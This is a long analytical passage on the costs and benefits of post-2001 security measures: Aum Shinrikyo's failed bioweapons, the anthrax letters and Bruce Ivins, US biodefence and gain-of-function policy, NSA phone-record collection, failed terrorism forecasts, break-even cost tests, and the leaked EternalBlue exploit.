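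Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons, but it lacked people with the right experience. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical feel for working with bacteria. Olson notes that the cult recruited plenty of scientists and engineers, most of them young, but did badly at recruiting biologists. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study came out, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought chemical weapons were more accessible, because a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

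The cult's culture also hindered its scientific work. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle ran the programme and carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the facilities, often without knowing what they were for. Asahara's whims set the priorities, and members also looked into plasma guns and earthquake machines. When a test on animals showed that a batch had no effect, the cult released it anyway. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid and fantasy-prone group is badly suited to work that needs sound scientific judgement. The need for secrecy also set the programme back. In 1990, after the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled weapons facilities that the police knew nothing about.

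The cult's sarin attacks partly succeeded. In June 1994 it released the gas in Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges hearing a case against it, and killed eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, timing the attack to disrupt police raids it knew were coming. The toll of the subway attack has since risen to 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*.

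People have used Aum to argue both that biological terrorism is nearly impossible and that it is inevitable. Bleek finds some comfort in the failure of even a rich and determined group. He also worries because the cult failed partly through bungling, which a later group may avoid, and because it kept trying for years despite its failures. Asahara himself concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

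The police had a chance to stop the cult through routine work. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, and officers took samples. Nobody tested them until after the subway attack almost two years later.

### The anthrax letters

The American anthrax letters went out in two batches, in September and October 2001, to media organisations and to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The sender dated them 11 September and wrote them in the voice of an Islamist militant. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people contracted anthrax and five died, including two postal workers in Washington. Another 31 people tested positive for exposure, and about 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms. Two big sorting centres closed, and one didn't reopen until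 2005.

For years the FBI did not know whether a state, a terrorist group or one person had sent the anthrax letters. It closely investigated Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and eventually cleared him. In 2007, investigators used genetic tests developed for the case to trace the spores to a flask at the same laboratory. Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, was responsible for the flask. The FBI concluded that Ivins had sent the letters alone. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the evidence.

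According to the Department of Justice, Ivins's motive was fear that the government would shut down the vaccine programme, which was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the attacks. If this is right, someone working on the defence created the threat that secured its funding. But the department inferred the motive from emails and remarks to friends, and it also described a man with severe mental illness who may not have acted for any one reason.

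The FBI asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, to review the science. The council published its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* in 2011. Its committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax and that the strain had not been genetically engineered. It found the genetic results consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask, but not proof of it. Similar mutations might have arisen independently, a possibility the investigators had not rigorously explored. The committee could not determine how much skill the sender needed. It concluded that the available science alone could not settle where the spores came from.

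This is not a finding that Ivins was innocent. The committee took no view on guilt, and it did not review the police evidence, such as Ivins's unusual hours alone in the laboratory on the nights before the mailings. The sceptics have a fair point about the flask, but much of the case for worrying about laboratories survives even if the FBI had the wrong man. Ames came from a single dead cow in Texas in 1981, the Army laboratory received it, and researchers then shared it with other laboratories. The Department of Justice says that nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. So the sender, whoever it was, very probably depended on a research collection. (The committee did want a closer look at inconsistent traces of Ames DNA from an overseas site linked to a terrorist group's alleged anthrax programme.)

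### Spending, stockpiles and laboratories

Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to more than $5 billion a year by the middle of the decade, before the FBI had concluded who sent the 2001 anthrax letters. During this expansion, Americans still expected a second wave of attacks from abroad, and experts were forecasting mass-casualty terrorism within years.

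Congress approved Project BioShield in 2004 because companies had little reason to develop vaccines against smallpox or anthrax. Development could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, almost nobody caught these diseases, and the only possible customer, the government, might not buy. Congress therefore set aside $5.6 billion over ten years so that companies could count on a sale if they delivered a usable product. The government bought anthrax vaccine, antitoxins against anthrax and botulism, a safer smallpox vaccine for people with weak immune systems, and treatments for radiation exposure.

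The first big contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian firm that was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million. The vaccine had stability problems, VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006 without having received any doses. The stockpile continued to rely on an older vaccine.

Meanwhile, universities, companies and government agencies were building laboratories. Biologists grade containment from level 1 to level 4. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled, and level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, which often have no vaccine or cure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the number of level 3 laboratories registered to work with agents on the government's list of dangerous agents had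 risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. A congressional commission reported in 2008 that nearly 15,000 people in about 400 facilities were authorised to handle those agents.

No equally good figure exists for 2001, because the government only began security checks on individuals after the attacks. The apparent growth therefore partly reflects better counting. The numbers are also a poor measure of skill, since many of the people counted work on diagnosis or look after animals, and few could do what the FBI believes Ivins did.

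The GAO told Congress in 2007 that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the number of high-containment laboratories, so none could say how much risk they posed in total. A laboratory that worked only with germs outside the official list did not have to register. The auditors cited Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker had caught a listed disease in its laboratory. In 2009 the GAO recommended a single body to plan and oversee the whole system, and in 2013 it found that the government still had none.

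Later accidents supported the auditors. In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax that they thought was dead. A year later the Defense Department admitted that an Army site in Utah had for years shipped live anthrax to laboratories expecting harmless samples. Nobody fell ill in either case.

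### How the argument fares

On the question of threat, the evidence from 2001 was real but pointed in an awkward direction. Aum had the will and the money but not the skill. The sender of the letters had the skill and apparently got both that and the material from the defenders' own world. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists the letters as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in those four decades. (In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh gave 751 people food poisoning in Oregon, but with a much milder germ and no deaths.)

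A programme designed around that record would have started with better vetting, tighter control of stocks and a rule against working alone. According to court papers filed by a therapist in 2008, Ivins had a history of homicidal threats going back to graduate school. These measures would have cost very little next to a new laboratory, but they would not have helped against a foreign group with its own supply, and officials in 2002 had good reason to think they might be facing one.

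The medical response to the 2001 anthrax attacks relied mainly on antibiotics that doctors already had. Defence against smallpox needed new vaccine, which policing could not replace, because routine vaccination had ended decades earlier, existing vaccine stocks were old, and treatment after infection was poor.

The two parts of the programme differ in how much they could help an attacker. Stockpiled smallpox vaccine, hospital beds and networks of diagnostic laboratories are of almost no use to a terrorist. Research with live agents, however, produces knowledge that would also help an attacker. Vaccine development requires some of this research. Defenders sometimes also study how an agent might be made more dangerous, so that they know what to prepare for, but the benefit of that work to defence is much less certain.

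Biodefence could keep a head start more easily than software defence because anthrax and smallpox don't change every few months. A vaccine that takes ten years to develop is still useful if the threat hasn't changed. A new or altered pathogen would remove that advantage, and the VaxGen contract shows how long it can take to develop a vaccine against even a familiar pathogen.

The case for the programme is weakest on side effects. If the FBI was right about Ivins, a US biodefence researcher carried out the worst biological attack in modern American history. The government's response to the attack gave many more people access to the same agents.

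### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the programme point first to its benefits against natural disease. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread through the United States in 2022, the main vaccine against it was the one the government had supported and bought for smallpox. Public health laboratories could test for the virus from the first case because the Laboratory Response Network already had a test for that family of viruses. The CDC and its partners had set up the network in 1999 to detect biological attacks, and it had processed more than 120,000 samples during the anthrax emergency. In 2013 DARPA gave the vaccine company Moderna up to $25 million to develop the messenger-RNA technology that it later used against Covid-19.

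Not every project brought such benefits. Tecovirimat, an antiviral that the government had stockpiled for smallpox, did not heal mpox sores any faster than a placebo in trials reported in 2024. BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the government set up in American cities in 2003, has produced repeated false alarms and never detected an attack. But a biodefence programme can be worthwhile even if some of its projects fail, and a vaccine is just as valuable when it protects people from a natural epidemic as when it protects them from terrorism.

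Defenders also say that there may have been no second attack because the biodefence effort worked. The record from 1975 to 2016 contains two serious attempts by non-state actors to spread highly dangerous biological agents, Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters. Both came before 2002. At a rate of two attempts in 27 years, about 1.1 would be expected in the following 15. If attempts occur at random, there is about a one in three chance of seeing none even if nothing has changed. Counting only from 1990, when Aum began, the expected number rises to 2.5 and the chance of none falls to 8 per cent. On this rough calculation, the lack of attempts after 2001 is weak evidence that something reduced the danger, and its strength depends on the starting year chosen.

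The biodefence programme is only one possible explanation for the rarity of biological attacks since 2001. Stockpiles reduce the harm from an attack, but it isn't obvious that they would deter a suicidal group from trying one. Stricter control of biological agents and the ordinary pursuit of terrorists might also have prevented attacks. Most terrorists have also preferred guns and bombs, which are easier to use and have usually killed more people. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02 per cent of all terrorist attacks.

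The reply to the concern about insiders is that none is known to have carried out an attack since. If an average of 10,000 people held clearance over the 24 years after 2002, that is 240,000 person-years without a known attack. This record is reassuring about vetting, or about scientists, but less so about rare, very harmful attacks. One person with a transmissible agent could do far more harm than all the letters did, and the chance of employing someone who would use one in an attack rises with the number of staff.

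Both sides can be right about different parts of the budget. The mpox vaccine is a good argument for buying vaccines, but it justifies the laboratories only to the extent that the vaccines depended on them. No agency was even counting the laboratories, so nobody could say how many the country needed. The critics' argument is strongest against that unplanned growth and very weak against the stockpile.

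### Research that makes pathogens more transmissible

The same dispute returned in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work would help health agencies decide which natural strains to watch and prepare vaccines. Critics replied that it created a danger that might never have arisen in nature, that the virus could escape in a laboratory accident, and that others could learn how to make it from the published papers. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, resumed funding in 2017 under a review system, and tightened the rules in 2024.

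In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, set the permanent rules and replaced the 2024 policy. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment or vaccines, and the re-creation of an extinct agent. A single independent body must review borderline projects before an agency can fund them. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

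The policy has large gaps. It does not ban privately funded research, and doing so would take further legal action. Institutions with federal funding must still report any such work they do. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational work, including the use of software to design new agents, though a White House group monitors how AI and biology develop together.

In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argues that the policy's broad categories will make the United States less able to respond to outbreaks, and that the money should go into safer facilities and training. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice. The article,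 from a Chinese business news site, also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which is an odd target for a policy on catastrophic risk because it spreads slowly and can be treated.

The suspension stays in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance, due in mid-November 2026, and set up the review body. How that body reads the word "potential" will largely determine which research can proceed, because the policy allows research that could produce a banned outcome but forbids research with a substantial risk of doing so.

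In August 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published a separate draft biosafety policy that comes closer to what the GAO had asked for. It would extend rules written for genetic engineering to all biohazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Laboratories would have to report any incident at containment levels 3 and 4 (NIH, table of changes, 2026). The policy would apply only to institutions that NIH supports, so it would still not cover a private laboratory with no NIH money.

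## Phone-record collection and terrorism forecasts after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led the US government to expand surveillance as well as biodefence. By the end of that year the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had begun collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in June 2013, when *The Guardian* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency with five members from both parties, then audited the programme with access to classified files, a check that is rare for capabilities that governments justify by terrorism.

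### Why the NSA wanted every record

PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the programme worked. Under a secret court order, renewed about every 90 days, certain phone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records daily. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could look up a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the third step would reach a million numbers.

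The FBI could already demand a suspect's phone records with a subpoena or a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. Collecting all records in advance had three advantages over this. A search took moments, while a demand to a phone company could take days or longer. Searches could go back five years, but companies had to keep records for only 18 months. They also showed indirect links. If suspect A often calls B, who is unknown to investigators, they may be too busy to request B's records and so never learn that B also calls C, whom they have been watching for years. The NSA collected everyone's records because it could not know beforehand whose would matter.

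PCLOB accepted that this gave the government abilities it would otherwise have lacked. Its doubt was about whether they had ever changed anything.

### Fifty-four successes

In the weeks after the leak, officials said that NSA surveillance had helped prevent dozens of attacks, and the intelligence agencies listed 54 "events" to which it had contributed. People soon began to describe these as 54 foiled plots. At a Senate hearing that October, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, agreed that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had any connection with the United States. The list also combined phone-record collection, which had played a part in 12 of the 54 events, with a separate programme for reading the messages of foreigners abroad.

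PCLOB examined all twelve cases. In five, the records only helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which saved investigators some time. In the other seven, they added details about suspects or plots the government already knew of, and the FBI had nearly always found those details by other means. PCLOB could not identify any threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". It also knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack.

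The case officials cited most often was a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States urgently asked him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi learned that he was being watched and abandoned the plan. The phone records contributed only a new number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about and did not arrest for another four months.

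Phone-record collection arguably identified a new suspect in only one case. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between a Somali number it was tracking and a San Diego number belonging to Basaaly Moalin. He was sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number had already come up in other investigations, so PCLOB thought the bureau might well have found him anyway. A federal appeals court went further in 2020, writing that if officials had given the impression that the phone records were important to Moalin's case, the classified file contradicted it.

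### The arguments for keeping it

Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the 2001 attacks. One of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls without knowing that he was in the United States. The agency already knew the Yemeni number, so the government could have asked American phone companies who had been calling it. The CIA knew who al-Mihdhar was and that he had a US visa, but did not tell the FBI. Better sharing of the intelligence the agencies already had would have helped more than a database of everybody's call records.

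Rachel Brand, one of two members who opposed ending the programme, made a better argument. A preventive tool should not have to prove itself by having already stopped an attack, she wrote, because its value may appear only when the next large plot comes and analysts have no time to spare. The majority answered that the records had supplied no warning of three attempts that did occur while the programme was running: Zazi's, the Christmas Day airliner bomb of 2009 and the Times Square car bomb of 2010. That is a small sample, but it is the right kind of evidence. Brand's argument on its own could defend any programme against any run of failures. (She did ask for formal reviews at regular intervals, so she was not claiming that no evidence could count.)

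The programme's drawbacks mostly concerned privacy and civil liberties. A list of calls can reveal that somebody rang a suicide helpline or an HIV clinic, and years of such lists reveal much more. PCLOB found no deliberate abuse, but the majority concluded that the database shifted power from citizens to the state, that it discouraged people from talking to journalists and campaigners, and that the law did not authorise it. They recommended closing it. Elisebeth Collins Cook, the other dissenter, wanted to change the programme rather than end it, but she agreed that the government had not yet shown that the existing design justified the risk to privacy.

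Congress ended bulk collection in 2015. Under the replacement programme, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two steps of a court-approved number. The agency still received records it had no right to, could not stop the errors from recurring, and suspended the programme in early 2019.

The programme cost over $100 million in three years, according to a separate statement in PCLOB's 2020 report. The NSA produced 15 intelligence reports from it, according to PCLOB, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. One of the two led the FBI to open an investigation, and the other led it to check on someone and take no further action. The yield was low partly because people had increasingly replaced phone calls with messaging apps since 2001. So narrowing the programme had reduced the intrusion without making the records any more useful.

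### Why Section 702 did better

In July 2014 the same board judged another NSA programme valuable. This one operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the contents of emails and calls, with the help of American companies, by targeting foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. In about 30 cases that the board reviewed, the programme had alerted the government to a terrorist or plot it hadn't known about. Zazi's case was one of them, because the courier in Pakistan was a Section 702 target.

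The programme succeeded because it was narrower than the collection of phone records, even though reading somebody's email is more intrusive than listing their calls. An analyst had to choose a particular person and give a reason to expect foreign intelligence from that person's messages. There were about 89,000 targets in 2013, a tiny fraction of the number of people whose calls were in the phone-record database. Because each collection began with a target and a purpose, an auditor could also trace a message from the target to the arrest and ask what would have happened without that message.

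The public has to take part of this on trust, because the agencies supplied the examples. The negative verdict on the phone records is the more secure of the two, because the agencies had a strong incentive to offer their best cases and the Moalin case was the best they offered.

Later reviews were more critical of Section 702. Foreign targets write to Americans, so the collected messages include many from Americans, and FBI staff could search the messages for an American by name without a warrant. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that an FBI employee had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. PCLOB's second report on the programme, published the same year, again found it valuable overall. But a majority of three concluded that the government had not shown the searches for Americans to be nearly as valuable, and wanted a court to approve them. Two members disagreed,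 and Congress renewed the programme in 2024 without requiring a warrant.

### How the forecasts turned out

The case for this surveillance rested on a belief that an attack far worse than those of 2001 was likely. Several prominent people made numerical forecasts of such an attack, and the deadlines they set have now passed.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in 2004 that on current trends terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb within ten years. He recalls in *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison, 2018) that he bet colleagues $51 against $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014, and was happy to lose. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked 85 security experts about four kinds of attack and reported their views in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). In December 2008, a commission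 that Congress had set up under two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent, forecast that unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and probably a biological one. The commission later repeated this forecast (WMD Commission, 2010).

| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004: nuclear terrorism | over 50% | end of 2014 | None |
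| Lugar, 2005: attack with a nuclear explosion | median 20%, mean 29.2% | 2015 | None |
| Lugar, 2005: major biological terrorism | median 20%, mean 32.6% | 2015 | None |
| Lugar, 2005: major chemical terrorism | median 15%, mean 30.5% | 2015 | No clear case |
| Lugar, 2005: "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | median 40%, mean 39.8% | 2015 | None |
| WMD Commission, 2008: terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction | over 50% | end of 2013 | Depends on the definition |
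| Allison, 2018: nuclear terrorism | 51% or more | end of 2024 | None |

The chemical entry is uncertain because insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007, though the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. The commission's forecast is harder to judge. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, said in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that a single letter bomb that killed one or several people would have counted under the government estimate behind the forecast. In 2013 somebody mailed the poison ricin to President Obama, but nobody was hurt. Under a definition that loose, the commission was nearly right, but few people would have taken "weapon of mass destruction" to mean that. Graham replied to this kind of criticism that the anthrax letters had killed few people but still cost billions of dollars.

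These forecasts are also weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be, because Allison answered Lugar's survey and, as the Belfer Center at Harvard noted, sat on the commission.

### What a quiet decade proves

An event given a 20 per cent chance should fail to happen four times out of five. Near the end of the survey's first five years, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) joked that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for the estimates to be valid. This was not quite fair, because the median five-year estimate for a nuclear attack was only 10 per cent. The decade passed without a nuclear attack, which refuted only the four people who had told Lugar that one was certain within ten years.

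Taken together, the forecasts look somewhat worse. If the four median estimates for ten years were right and the risks were independent, the chance of escaping all four kinds of attack was about one in three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6). Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, and put the combined risk at up to 70 per cent. The experts also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, which is less rare than such attacks. Their median guess was that four more countries would get nuclear weapons within ten years, but only North Korea did.

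Allison compares his first forecast to a coin with a 51 per cent chance of heads. A single tails is little evidence about the coin, and he thinks it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to prove him wrong statistically. Proof would take that long, but people should lose confidence in his estimate much sooner. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* lists rival estimates from the same years, including one by the weapons analyst David Albright of less than 1 per cent over ten years. Somebody who began with no preference between 51 per cent and 1 per cent should favour the lower figure by two to one after one quiet decade (99 to 49), and by four to one after two. The period covered by Allison's second forecast also passed without an attack.

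Higher forecasts are less consistent with the absence of a nuclear terrorist attack. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that the chance of one on a European or American city was 10 to 20 per cent a year. If that risk had stayed constant, the chance of going 19 years without an attack would be 14 per cent at the bottom of his range and 1.4 per cent at the top.

A harder problem is that Allison and the commission both predicted what would happen unless governments acted, and governments did act. In the years around Allison's forecast, more than a dozen countries gave up all their weapons-usable nuclear material, and operators closed or converted over 50 research reactors that had used highly enriched uranium. This may have changed the odds, as Allison suggests. But the outcome can't test the warning if an attack would have counted as confirming it and the absence of one is credited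 to the response. Evidence about the steps before an attack would be more useful, such as how often police catch people trying to buy stolen uranium.

Allison doubts that analysts, himself included, understand terrorism well. He thinks the terrorists' main weakness has been organisation, which fits what happened at Aum Shinrikyo. He also says it hardly matters whether the risk is 51 or 15 per cent, since the consequences would be devastating and the precautions are cheap. That seems right for locking up uranium, and a failed forecast does not make the locks a waste of money. The argument is much weaker for expensive or intrusive measures, where the difference between 51 per cent and 1 per cent may decide whether they are justified.

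### The break-even test

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, offer a way to judge spending without settling on a probability first. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use four quantities: the likelihood of a successful attack, the loss it would cause, the share of that risk which a security measure removes, and the measure's cost. The first three multiplied together give the benefit. Since likelihood is the hardest to know, they suggested in Slate turning the sum round and asking how many attacks it would take to justify the expense:

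required attacks per year = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year, an attack would cause $5 billion of damage, and the measure removes 10 per cent of the risk. For each attack that would otherwise happen, the measure prevents $500 million of damage on average. To justify it on these figures, a supporter has to believe that terrorists would otherwise carry out at least two such attacks every year.

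The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar calculation based on lives saved. The United States spent $978.5 billion on the counterterrorism part of homeland security from 2002 to 2017. If each life is valued at $15 million, that spending would have had to save 65,233 people to break even, or about 4,100 a year. Terrorists killed 172 people in the country over the same period. The calculation leaves out damage to property and the wider economy, but that damage would have to be enormous to close the gap.

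The test's main weakness is that its result depends on the share of risk a programme removes, which no formula can determine. The phone-record programme that began in 2015 cost roughly $33 million a year. If it removed 10 per cent of the risk of a $5 billion attack, one such attack would have to be expected every 15 years for the programme to break even. If it removed 0.1 per cent, nearly seven would have to be expected every year. PCLOB's audits suggest the actual share was close to zero. The test also counts only money, so a cheap programme can pass even if it greatly harms everybody's privacy.

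The most serious objection to the test concerns very large losses. If the $5 billion attack is replaced with a nuclear one that costs $1 trillion, the $1 billion measure breaks even at one attack per century. An average taken from past attacks may be badly wrong if most of the expected harm comes from a single event that has not happened yet. Scouras adds that multiplying likelihood by consequence hides the difference between a remote catastrophe and a frequent smaller harm, which matters for policy. But a large enough loss will justify almost any measure, including the worldwide surveillance that some writers have proposed, unless its supporters must also show that the event is reasonably likely and that the measure would stop it. Airport screening, for example, may well reduce the risk of hijacking by a tenth without reducing the risk of a bomb in a shipping container.

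Critics also object that nobody can observe deterrence, because a would-be attacker who sees the guards and stays at home leaves no record. The formula counts deterred attacks among those that would have happened without the measure, but supporters have to estimate that number, and others can then judge whether it is plausible. The same uncertainty can also make a measure look better than it is, because an attacker deterred from one target may choose another, in which case the total risk falls by less than the risk at the guarded site.

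Mueller and Stewart think that much of the loss from terrorism comes from the response to it. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they call avoiding overreaction "by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure". Graham's point about the anthrax letters supports them, though he may not have intended it to, because most of those billions went on the panic and the investigation that followed.

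## Hacking tools made for security: EternalBlue, Cobalt Strike and OSS-Fuzz

The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, which requires software flaws that nobody has repaired. For more than five years it used an exploit called EternalBlue. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published it, and other governments used it in two of the most destructive cyberattacks on record.

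Cobalt Strike and OSS-Fuzz are also dual-use tools. Ransomware gangs adopted Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing a company's defences, but OSS-Fuzz, a free service in which Google searches open-source software for flaws, has mostly helped that software's maintainers.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue used a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. It worked without the victim making a mistake, such as opening an attachment, so an attacker could build it into a program that spread from machine to machine by itself.

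NSA staff understood the danger. According to The Next Web (2017), the agency debated the risk of keeping the exploit and went on using it in the meantime. A former employee told the Washington Post that if a target had noticed EternalBlue and turned it on the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable, a remark repeated in IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*

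The Shadow Brokers, whom nobody has publicly identified, began releasing NSA tools in August 2016. EternalBlue's turn came the following year:

- January 2017: the group posted screenshots of a set of NSA tools that included EternalBlue.
- 14 March: Microsoft released a patch for the flaw.
- 14 April: the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.
- 12 May: the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world.
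- 27 June: NotPetya used it again.

Russo, in an article on an Indiana University website, infers that the screenshots forced the NSA to tell Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft cancelled its monthly patches in February and fixed the flaw in March. Fortune (2017) reported that the agency told Microsoft after learning of the theft. The security experts it quoted thought the NSA had acted responsibly, and put more of the blame on the leakers and on users who had not installed the patch.

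WannaCry infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, by The Next Web's count. English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments, and Britain's health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated worldwide losses of up to $4 billion.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their data back by paying. It began with a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software and reached companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, told *Wired* that the White House put the worldwide damage at $10 billion, though that figure is rough.

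The US and British governments attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence, so neither attack is a clear example of a non-state threat. Criminals also used EternalBlue. The security firm Proofpoint found a gang that had begun using it before WannaCry to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The exploit did spread from a state to criminals, but other states did most of the known damage with it.

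Defenders also had a head start, because the patch came out 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but many needed longer. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* used data on flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and on repairs at nearly 500 organisations. When a patch came out before any exploit code, those organisations took 97 days to fix half of the vulnerable instances. At a steady rate, about two-thirds would still have been unpatched after 59 days, and just under half after 105. For Microsoft products, they took only about 22 days to fix half. But they were customers of Kenna, which sells help with patching, so they were probably quicker than most.

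The patch did not fully protect machines against NotPetya either. Besides the stolen government exploit, the program used a version of Mimikatz, a tool that a security researcher had published for free, to collect passwords from infected machines. It then logged in to patched machines with those passwords.

### Whether to keep a flaw or report it

The US government decides what to do with newly discovered flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from the Obama administration. The Trump administration published the process's charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's release to growing concern about hoarded exploits and the loss of classified hacking tools.

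An agency that learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a board of ten departments and agencies, which decides whether to disclose it. The members consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how many users would install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work. If they can't agree, they vote. Each year they review the flaws they have kept secret. An agency doesn't have to submit a flaw that it got from a foreign partner or a seller under a secrecy agreement.

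Outsiders can't tell how often the board favours defence. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence's office reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including 10 it had withheld in earlier years. The number of flaws it still withholds is secret.

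The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on the assumption that nobody else will find it, which insiders call NOBUS, for "nobody but us". That assumption may well have been correct for EternalBlue, since there is no public evidence that anyone else found the flaw independently in those five years. But the secret was stolen, and the rediscovery rates discussed earlier do not measure the risk of theft.

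The target of an exploit can also copy it, as the former NSA employee feared. Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a hacking group widely linked to China, had been using versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec thought Buckeye had probably rebuilt them from traces of an NSA attack.

These extra risks can change the decision. In an invented example, somebody else has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw each year, which makes the chance of losing the secret that way 23 per cent over five years. If there is also a 3 per cent annual chance of theft and a 2 per cent annual chance that someone copies the exploit when it is used, the five-year total rises to 40 per cent.

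If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have patched it years before WannaCry, and far fewer vulnerable machines would have been left in 2017. But the agency would have lost a source of intelligence that former officials described to the Washington Post as extraordinarily productive. Outsiders can't weigh that loss because they don't know what the NSA learned. Reporting a flaw also doesn't guarantee safety. In 2008 and 2009, the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

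### From SATAN to Metasploit

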